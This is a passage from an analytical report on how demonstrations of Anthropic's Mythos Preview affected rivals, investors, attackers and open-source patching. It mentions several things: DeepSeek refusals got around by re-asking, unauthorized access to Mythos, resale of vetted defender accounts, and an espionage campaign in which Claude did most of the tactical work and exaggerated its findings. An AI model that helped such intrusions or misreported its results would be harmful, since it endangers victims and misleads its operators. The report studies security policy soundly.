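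Open models do have advantages for anyone Anthropic would turn away. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. DeepSeek's model also sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again. A developer can monitor or ban users of a closed model, but not people who run an open model on their own machines.

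The announcement therefore gave people who depended on open models little they could use in April. Their *p* rose, but their *c* was still too high. Their *c* has been falling since, and they already know what to try once a good enough model is available, including which prompt to use and the order in which to search the files. That part of the demonstration effect would appear months after the announcement, when it would be very hard to separate from the effect of the new model.

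The narrowing gap is weak evidence that Mythos Preview made Chinese developers work faster. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5, a comparable closed model released in November 2025. That puts its release in about April, too early to be a response. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview was announced, but most of the work on it was probably complete before the announcement.

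### 360 and "China's version of Mythos"

The clearest public reaction came from Beijing. On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, presented two tools: Tulongfeng, which looks for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, which automates defence. According to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he called Tulongfeng China's version of Mythos and said that a weapon of such power "cannot be held only by others". He admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, but said China could not put off the search for vulnerabilities until they caught up.

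Zhou argued on security grounds, and a state that took his argument seriously would have reason to spend. He warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws while China had no equivalent. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that he also compared Mythos to nuclear weapons, which he said had prevented nuclear war because both sides had them. The race models describe this kind of rivalry.

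The announcement alone might not have provoked this speech. Earlier in June, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Fable 5, a less powerful relative of Mythos. Zhou presented the ban as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly, so he was reacting to American export policy as well as to what Mythos could do. Anthropic's own restrictions may also have contributed, since the company publicized the model's abilities while keeping most of the world from using it. Restricting access protects software owners from people who would misuse the model, but it may also give a rival state a stronger reason to build its own.

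Zhou had other reasons to sound alarmed. He belongs to China's top political advisory body, and his company sells security services to government clients, as Quartz (2026) notes. The company also finds vulnerabilities, so a speech that treats this work as a national asset helps to market it.

His figures are hard to assess. 360 said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may be genuine flaws awaiting confirmation, or may include duplicates and false alarms. The journalist Carly Page (2026), in *Sanctioned Chinese cyber giant claims AI can rival Anthropic's Mythos*, points out that the company published no technical evidence. But 360's approach is plausible. It combines several existing models with the company's own security tools and expertise, much as NSFOCUS did to get its high score on reproducing known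 flaws.

The tool was also older than its name. In April, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, reviewed earlier statements by 360. The company had said that it used a system of cooperating AI agents to help win the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, and that the system had found close to 1,000 vulnerabilities in all. Insurance Journal adds that earlier in the year 360 had announced AI tools for finding flaws and building the exploit chains attackers need to break into a computer. 360 can't have developed all this in the few weeks after 7 April.

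SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports two reasons to doubt 360's earlier claims. Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding one of the Windows flaws that 360 claimed. Benincasa thought the system was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up particular stages of the work, than to Mythos Preview.

According to Red Hot Cyber, when 360 launched Tulongfeng in June, it cited nearly 1,000 flaws in popular software and an Office vulnerability that had gone unnoticed for eight years. 360 had already claimed both by April, so at least part of Tulongfeng was an existing project with a new name. The rise from about 1,000 vulnerabilities to 3,432 could mean that 360 greatly expanded the work after Anthropic's announcement, or that it started counting flaws in less popular software. 360 gave no budget or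 staff numbers that would settle this.

*China's Mythos Moment*, an analysis from OODA Loop, argues that once one nation demonstrates a new capability, its competitors invest to close the gap. Zhou's speech fits that description, but the analysis does not consider that a competitor may have already started, as 360 had. The most likely effect of Mythos Preview was to give Zhou a better argument for work in progress, just as Mayhem's brief lead over two human teams had given Xu Guibao one nine years earlier. It is unknown whether the argument brought in money, but the timing was favorable because Chinese state media were already writing about Mythos's "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities".

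The announcement probably had even less effect on the wider effort to build a Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview. Chinese companies were already trying to match the best American models at everything, and if hacking skill comes with general progress, their models will gain it whether or not the companies intend it. Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu, expects a Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview before the first quarter of 2027.

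However, even a small addition to 360's work could matter, because Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to the government before making them public. Benincasa argues that this lets security agencies use them for intrusions. A flaw that a Chinese company finds in order to have it fixed may therefore be used in an attack first.

### What investors could conclude

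It is harder to show that the announcement led investors to put money into the capability. Share prices respond within hours, so their timing is easy to check, but they are a poor measure of investment in research. If a model can search an operating system for vulnerabilities at a cost of less than $20,000, shareholders may expect companies that sell vulnerability scanning, such as Qualys or Tenable, to earn less. Selling their shares may push the price down, but it doesn't fund a better model.

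A rise in Anthropic's value would be more relevant, because a company with a higher valuation can raise money more cheaply. Investors respond to news of this kind, as they did when rumours about encryption lifted Anthropic's stock price in November. But in April they were also learning how good Mythos Preview was at everything else. A model that is better at programming is worth a great deal to customers with no interest in security, so a higher valuation after the launch would not show that the hacking results caused the increase.

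Venture capital goes more directly into building things, but it is slow because founders and investors usually negotiate for weeks or months before they announce a funding round. A security start-up that announced funding in late April may well have agreed to it before Anthropic announced Mythos, and a total for the whole quarter would mix old decisions with new ones. The most convincing evidence would be a round that investors began to discuss after 7 April, with Mythos among the stated reasons, or a round that they enlarged at the last moment.

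Investors already had reasons to back such companies. DARPA's contest had shown that automated systems could find and repair flaws in real software, and small groups were making some money from the work. NebuSec, a security research group that had spent months building AI agents, says its agent found more than 300 bugs in the Linux kernel and earned over $200,000 in bug bounties. The announcement could make an investor more confident in a business like this, but it could equally deter one, because a start-up whose product is a system for guiding language models could struggle to sell it if the next model needs only a one-line prompt. In the threshold model, *p* goes up while *V* goes down, so the investor may be no more willing to invest than before.

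The largest specific sum attached to the announcement is Anthropic's $100 million in credits, more than three times Microsoft's estimate of what the AI Cyber Challenge cost. The credits were for Anthropic's own product, valued at list price, so they probably cost the company less than that. They paid for searches by organisations that wanted to repair their software, so they count more as spending on defence than as investment in a stronger model.

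## Did attackers act on the demonstrations?

News of Mythos Preview reached criminals and foreign spies as well as investors. But attackers who hear that AI can find software flaws may not want to use it, or may lack the skill, money or access to do so. Attackers discuss the news, so evidence that they have heard of a capability is easy to find, but evidence that a demonstration led them to attack anyone is much rarer.

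### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

The best-known case of a warning that gave attackers an idea is a message about biological weapons from 15 April 1999. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying about how easy they were to make. Al-Zawahiri and Atif started a weapons programme the next month. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

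This is strong evidence of an attention hazard, because al-Zawahiri explained his interest privately and at the time. He may have been thinking of US Defense Secretary William Cohen, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax it would take to kill half of Washington. But al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction did not depend on Cohen. The group had a committee for them, and former CIA director George Tenet traced its interest to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two accounts could both be right, since the cult's attack may have started a general interest that American warnings then directed towards biological weapons.

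The programme achieved little on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way forward, but the Pakistani microbiologist who took the job could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained that he had too little money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000 and replaced him with someone who had only a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory after the US-led coalition intervened in Afghanistan in October 2001. A more alarming account from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the project as sophisticated and meant for a mass-casualty attack on the United States. The aim was ambitious, but the tiny budget and the failure to obtain a dangerous strain suggest that the project was not sophisticated. Because the war cut the work short, nobody knows how far it would have got.

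In the investment model, the warnings raised al-Qaeda's *p* and led it to greatly underestimate *c*. Demonstrations of AI could mislead attackers in the same way, by making them want something they then fail to obtain.

### A zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI

On 11 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent criminals had planned a mass attack together, using a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The flaw let anyone with a valid password get past the second login check. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw, and thinks this may have stopped the attack before it began. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build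 a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals had made mistakes that probably interfered with the exploit.

Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit code read like a textbook, with detailed help menus and lengthy explanations, and it included a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. On the discovery, Google argues that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which language models are good at noticing and fuzzers tend to miss. A skilled person could also have noticed it.

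The case cannot be clearly linked to the announcement of Mythos Preview. O'Brien (2026) reports in *‘It’s here’* that Google said the criminals had most likely used neither Mythos nor its own model, Gemini. Google did not name the model they used, and its report does not include a start date, so they may have started before 7 April.

The criminals used another model, but they could still have got the idea from hearing about Mythos. Showing that they did would take evidence of what prompted them, and Google has published none. AI agents had been finding real flaws since 2024, so the criminals already had plenty of reason to try before Mythos.

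### State-backed hackers

Some attackers were using AI heavily before Mythos Preview became public. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The model sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

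Anthropic detected this campaign almost seven months before it announced Mythos Preview, so the announcement can't have caused the campaign. DARPA published the results of the AI Cyber Challenge about five weeks before the detection, which would have left the group very little time to build its attack framework in response. Anthropic's account does not connect the campaign to the competition. The group could have learned Claude's capabilities by using it, as any customer could.

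Later cases fit the dates better, but the attackers' motive is still unknown. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in November Google described exploit_agent, a system that searched software updates for flaws, wrote exploits and used them. It was the first time Google had seen attackers fully automate both discovery and exploitation. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished this from an attack in which AI handles every stage of an intrusion. The attackers could have taken the idea from Anthropic's announcement, but they also had better models than a year earlier, which could alone explain the change.

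### What forum members wanted and what they managed

Criminals rarely explain themselves in public, but many talk to each other on forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a large collection of forum posts held at the University of Cambridge. Sophos and ReliaQuest, two security companies, published their own reviews, *AI in the underground* and *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*.

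| Study | Material | Main findings | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 threads up to December 2025, about 3,200 of them read closely, plus 575 read for an update to July 2026 | AI saves skilled members time on ordinary coding and does little for novices | Academics who are openly critical of AI hype |
| Sophos | Selected posts, many from spring 2026, with no sample size | Curiosity, doubt and many untested claims | Sells security products |
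| ReliaQuest | Selected posts, with no sample size | Most members would rather misuse existing models than build their own | Sells security services |

Sophos gives the most direct evidence about Mythos Preview. Established forum members discussed Anthropic's announcement. Some were sceptical, and many speculated about what AI might do, but Sophos does not describe anyone who changed plans because of the announcement.

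Interest in AI on the forums was also rising before the announcement. Hughes and colleagues found that members began using Claude on a large scale in January 2026, at about the same time as the software industry, and mostly for general programming. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. They attributed the lack of advanced methods partly to members' low technical skill. Novices did better with ready-made scripts because they could not spot or fix errors in a model's code. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with the help of a Chinese model, another replied that a security analyst would celebrate if the next generation of malware looked like this.

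News that a better model exists does not help people in this position. Some forum members have recognized this. ReliaQuest quotes a Russian-language thread in which someone asked why nobody had built a capable AI hacker. Members replied that models made too many things up, could not process enough information at once, and would cost more to develop than most criminals could afford.

ReliaQuest found forum members trying to buy the less restricted accounts that AI companies give to vetted defenders. One seller advertised such accounts at $140 and later at up to $600, citing high demand, although ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real. If they were, programmes meant to help defenders had also created something for attackers to buy. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders gained access to Mythos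 Preview itself on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) incorrectly gives the date as February.

Both security companies have a commercial reason to pick alarming posts, but they also report doubt and failure, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible. The Cambridge study is the most systematic. Hughes and colleagues read random selections of threads as well as the ones that looked most relevant. The study's main weakness is that it covers only forums anyone can join, and the people behind the zero-day that Google caught may never have mentioned it there. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming this kind of crime, tools and services based on it would have turned up for sale. That argument is reasonable for cheap, repeatable methods but less convincing for zero-days, which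 lose their value once too many people know about them.

### Attackers' use of defensive tools

Attackers reuse tools published for security testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that a suspected Chinese group had used two of them, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. By November Google had also seen attackers use the open-source frameworks CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. The targets of those using CAIRN included American aerospace organisations. The espionage group that Anthropic caught relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools and used Claude to coordinate them. On the forums, Sophos found that a member had recommended Metatron, a free AI assistant for security testing, on 5 April, two days before the Mythos announcement.

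Attackers also reuse defenders' records. Google found attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contains more than 85,000 real cases from WooYun, a Chinese platform where researchers reported software vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2016 to get them fixed. The add-on helps a model approach code as an experienced researcher would, and the attackers were trying to use it to find new flaws.

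None of these accounts mentions the code that the AI Cyber Challenge finalists published in August 2025. One likely reason is that the finalists' programs search source code and write patches, while the tools attackers borrowed were mostly for probing live systems. An intelligence agency that adapted the code would also do so on its own computers, where Google and Anthropic could not see it. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that no attacker has used the code.

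Tools that attackers borrow count as part of a project's direct contribution, since they lower *c* whether or not a public result impressed anyone. The same is true of published flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a serious flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups joined in within a week. They were responding to the details of the flaw, and would presumably have done the same if a person had found it.

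### Which attackers could a demonstration move?

The attackers most likely to be swayed by a demonstration are skilled criminal groups that can afford good models and programmers but have not been sure that AI is worth the trouble. They resemble the actor in the investment model whose cost is 30 and who starts investing once *p* rises. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more posts from people looking to hire or work with AI specialists, so some criminals are evidently willing to pay. States with small hacking programmes may be in a similar position. Chinese and North Korean groups that already use AI need no convincing, although a demonstration might lead them to expand or try different targets. Most forum members would not invest, with or without a demonstration, until someone sells them a tool that takes little skill to use.

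Even the groups that could be persuaded may learn more from other attackers than from defenders. Sophos describes a forum administrator who posted news of an attack on Mexican government networks in which someone had used Claude, and members discussed it. The news showed them what a person like themselves could do with a model they could get, whereas Anthropic's announcement showed what a rich laboratory could do with a model it would not sell them. In Tenet's account of al-Qaeda, one group of attackers likewise followed the example of another.

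Counts of attacks are unlikely to show whether attackers acted on the demonstrations. Help Net Security reports that, by Google's count, attackers exploited 127 vulnerabilities in 2025, or about 10.6 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 17.6 a month. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, so exploited flaws that were already known more than doubled, from under three a month to nearly seven. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits faster. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) also stresses this explanation. But the 2026 averages combine months before and after the Mythos announcement. Attackers also had more vulnerabilities to choose from, because the number disclosed each month doubled between January and August.

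A small effect would not show up in these figures. At 11 zero-days a month, the total from April to August would be about 55, and chance could easily move it by seven in either direction. If the announcement had prompted one more zero-day attack each month, the five extra cases would probably go unnoticed.

The AI companies' records would be more useful. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could count how often the accounts they banned had asked for help finding unknown vulnerabilities in each week before and after 7 April. They could compare those counts with requests for help writing fraudulent emails, which the announcement gave nobody a new reason to make. If only the vulnerability requests jumped, that would suggest the demonstration had influenced attackers, particularly if they had copied the approach Anthropic described. The records would still exclude attackers who ran open models on their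 own machines.

They would also not show why an attacker had started. Investigators need private messages to learn that, such as al-Zawahiri's, which were discovered because a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Kabul bought two computers that the seller said had come from Atif's office.

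## How much software did the defensive projects fix?

Whatever attackers gained from the demonstrations has to be weighed against the flaws that defensive projects removed. Project Glasswing has the most results to report, and Anthropic publishes running totals for its work on open-source software. From the start, Anthropic's model found flaws much faster than people could check and repair them.

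### Where the findings piled up

By 22 May 2026, six weeks after Glasswing's launch, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives details for the 6,202 that the model rated high or critical.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Model rated the finding high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had assessed it | 1,752 |
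| They confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

False alarms explain little of the fall. Of the 1,752 findings that people assessed, 90.6% were real, though almost a third of the real ones were less serious than the model had rated them. No one had yet reviewed most of the other findings. Anthropic paid six security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already existed and write a report. After that work, Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed flaws to report.

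The last two rows depend on maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, often as volunteers. Several told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down so they could design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The count of 75 was early, because maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw and most of the reports were recent. Anthropic also thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers had not announced.

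The 530 include 175 flaws that nobody outside the projects had checked, so the table is not a strict sequence. Some maintainers had asked for everything the model found, and Anthropic sent it to them directly.

### Reports grew faster than patches

The totals for all severities run from May to November. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the May figures to a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) gives the latest figures on the dashboard itself.

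| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the backlog tripled in that time. They were fixing about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic was reporting about 650. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Some of the backlog will turn out to be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

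Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, thinks the results are much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since September. He took these figures from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The ledger lags behind the dashboard, perhaps because it shows a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends. The dashboard showed 421 patches in September, when Garrity reviewed the project in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and 629 in November. By that measure, maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws in two months.

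Garrity also found 442 public vulnerability records, known as CVEs, that he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. In April, VulnCheck had counted 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing. These counts show that the project had not greatly changed the public record of vulnerabilities, but they are a poor measure of repairs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, point out that software makers don't have to publish a record for a flaw they find in their own code.

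His doubts about severity have better support. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated by September, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers know which parts of their program an attacker can reach. Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic this autumn and decided that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Serious vulnerabilities may be unusually hard to find in curl, since many people have already searched its code.

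### Moving the bottleneck

In October Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. Penetration testers had checked 97 serious findings from an early version. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption library much of the internet uses, said the reports he received were as good as reports from people and sometimes better. A report that includes a working exploit is especially useful because an engineer can verify it immediately.

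With the service, maintainers no longer wait for an outside reviewer, but they have to check the findings themselves. Anthropic therefore offers it to teams that can already keep up with verified reports, and unverified findings have no 90-day deadline. The service is least useful to projects with nobody to read the reports, even though they may need the most help. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to find flaws are likely to fail if they ignore a project's ability to respond.

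Money could ease the shortage, depending on how it is spent. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations, and in August it announced another $35 million in credits for its models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but someone who understands the project still has to decide whether a patch is right.

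TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) describes Project Lightwell, for which Red Hat and IBM have promised $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. They announced it seven weeks after Glasswing, but Glasswing may not have prompted it. Companies rarely plan something so large that quickly, and Red Hat's Gunnar Hellekson said that vulnerabilities had been rising sharply before Mythos appeared. Still, if Glasswing prompted even a small part of the spending, that part could do more for open-source software than the patches Anthropic has counted so far.

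### Firefox and other software with paid engineers

Mozilla fixed far more flaws in one product, and did it in weeks. Its browser Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025. In April 2026 it received 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

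Mozilla could move quickly because it owns the code and employs people to repair it. After Anthropic sent it some flaws in February, Mozilla built a system that pointed a model at one file at a time, told it the file contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. The tests let engineers discard guesses that nobody could reproduce. The system also removed duplicates and tracked each flaw until a fix shipped. Mozilla first ran it with Claude Opus 4.6, so when Mythos Preview arrived, engineers only had to change the model. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days of work over several months.

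Fixing a flaw in Firefox doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. Mozilla treats certain kinds of memory error as serious without building an exploit to check that an attacker could use them. This is sensible, since proving that each flaw was exploitable would take time away from fixing them. The browser also confines the code that handles web pages, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take control of a computer.

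Firefox kept receiving many fixes in the autumn. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Firefox 159 included 167 security patches in October. Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds itself, where it used to group them, so recent counts of notices would be higher even if the number of flaws had not changed.

Other companies have also patched their own code quickly. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, fixed over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a model less capable than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers had fixed less than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies having their own staff and not needing to coordinate with volunteers. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by late May. Anthropic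 didn't say how many they fixed in total, but one partner, Palo Alto Networks, included more than five times its usual number of patches in a release.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge fixed very little directly. The finalists' systems wrote 12 patches for real flaws during the final. Former contestants' later work on Linux at Microsoft led to 38 fixes.

### Would an attacker have found the same flaw?

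Patching a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. If none would have, the patch may do harm by revealing the flaw to attackers, who can use it on machines that haven't been updated. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, made this argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005). He concluded that searching for flaws was hard to justify unless other people were likely to rediscover the same ones or the search noticeably reduced the number left.

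Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 reported flaws and estimated the figure at 15% to 20%. If those rates stayed constant for five years, outsiders would find about 25% of the flaws at RAND's rate and 56% to 67% at the higher rates.

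The two samples help explain the difference. The flaws in RAND's sample came from people who kept them secret and had reason to choose ones that would last. Herr and his colleagues used reports of flaws in popular software, such as browsers and phone operating systems, which many people were searching. The number that matters here is how often attackers found flaws that defenders had found, and neither study could measure it.

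AI probably raises the rate at which researchers independently find the same flaws. Human researchers have different habits and specialities, but people who give the same model a similar prompt are likely to find the same flaws. Poireault (2026) writes in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, has described researchers with the same AI tools reporting the same flaws. Garrity found that 18 of the flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

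He also cites the 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates, 23% of the total, as a sign that other people were finding flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The high share suggests that a model often finds the same flaw more than once, though it may partly reflect single bugs that cause crashes in several places.

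The more often flaws are rediscovered, the more valuable a fix is, because an attacker is more likely to find the flaw. But each defender matters less, because another defender is also more likely to find it. Suppose an attacker would have found a flaw in June and a different defender would have had it fixed in July. A patch in May then prevents one month of attacks. If the other defender would have taken five years, the same patch prevents almost five years of attacks. AI search may therefore increase the number of fixes that prevent attacks, while shortening the time each fix prevents them.

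### Does finding flaws leave fewer?

Rescorla's other condition is depletion, meaning that each fix makes the next flaw harder to find. This happens if a program contains a limited number of flaws and programmers add few new ones. Rescorla found no clear sign that discoveries declined as software aged. *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, was more encouraging. Of the flaws reported over seven and a half years, 62% were already in the first version studied, and people were finding those old flaws less often by the end.

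But the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was 27 years old, so it was already there for most of the study period. The rate of discovery can fall because searchers have found nearly everything their methods can find. A better method then finds flaws that the old one missed.

Progress is just as hard to measure in Firefox. Mozilla wrote in April that "the defects are finite" (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*). By November, OpenAI's researchers had used a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 more defects that Mozilla rated high-severity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). That is fewer than the 180 in Firefox 150, but it doesn't show that Firefox is running out of defects, because the two searches used different models and probably different amounts of computing power, and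 Firefox's code had changed in between.

A fairer test would run one model on an old and a new version of a program at the same cost. If the model found 100 flaws in the old version and 20 in the new one, defenders would have removed most of the flaws it could find. Attackers using the same model would then gain little, even if a better model could still find hundreds of flaws.

Defenders can also remove a whole type of flaw at once. Several researchers had escaped Firefox's protections by altering shared objects that privileged code relied on. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately, and its engineers later saw AI models try this route many times and fail. Checking new code before release would also slow the arrival of new flaws. Mozilla plans to do this automatically, and Anthropic wrote in June that many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview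 this way.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Attackers can buy better models too, so the effect of AI depends on what happens when both sides find more flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search little, each finds a few flaws, including some that only attackers find. The number of flaws known only to attackers grows as both search more, then falls to almost none once both can find nearly every flaw.

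To illustrate the argument, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of each other. If defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, attackers are left with 100 × *x* × (1 − *fx*) usable flaws on average.

| Chance of finding each flaw (*x*) | Defenders fix all they find | They fix half | They fix 12% |
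|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50 | 80 |

In this example, when defenders fix everything they find, attackers do best at *x* = 0.5 and worse after that. When defenders fix half or less, attackers keep gaining however much both sides improve. Better search therefore comes to favour defence only if defenders repair in time more than half of what they find. Open-source maintainers had patched 12% of Anthropic's reports by November. They will fix more of those eventually, but the 12% also leaves out the thousands of candidates that nobody had reported to them. Mozilla appears to be much closer to the first column.

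The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is too pessimistic if both use similar models. Defenders would then tend to find the flaws that attackers were about to find, so each repair would hinder attackers more. Defenders would still need to make the repairs, because attackers can use a flaw that both sides know about until someone fixes it.

### After the patch is public

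A published patch can put anyone who hasn't installed it at risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. In open-source software, the code change is often public before users can get the update. Mozilla keeps its detailed bug reports private until most users have updated, but the changed code is visible.

AI makes this gap more dangerous. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress, tested the open-weight model GLM 5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model worked backwards from those fixes and compromised six recent Firefox releases (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). One of these attacks cost about $1,000 in computing.

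Hellekson estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. If a company takes exactly 40 days and an attacker needs three weeks to turn the patch into an exploit, the company is exposed for 19 days. If a model can write the exploit in one day, the company is exposed for 39 days, about twice as long.

Keeping a flaw secret also protects users less than it used to. Maintainers sometimes agree to keep a flaw quiet while they prepare a fix, but small public clues can reveal it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, so projects need to patch and release faster. Mozilla has moved Firefox to a faster release cycle since September. This gets fixes sooner to people whose browsers update automatically,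 but does little for a company that tests every update before installing it.

### From patches to prevented harm

The following example combines these factors for only the 629 open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by November, assuming that each would otherwise have gone unpatched for another year.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws patched | 629 | Anthropic's dashboard |
| Share that are serious | 51% | Maintainers' ratings, for the part of the ledger that has them |
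| Someone else finds the flaw that year | 15% | Lower estimate from Herr, Schneier and Morris |
| That person is an attacker who uses it | 20% | Assumption |
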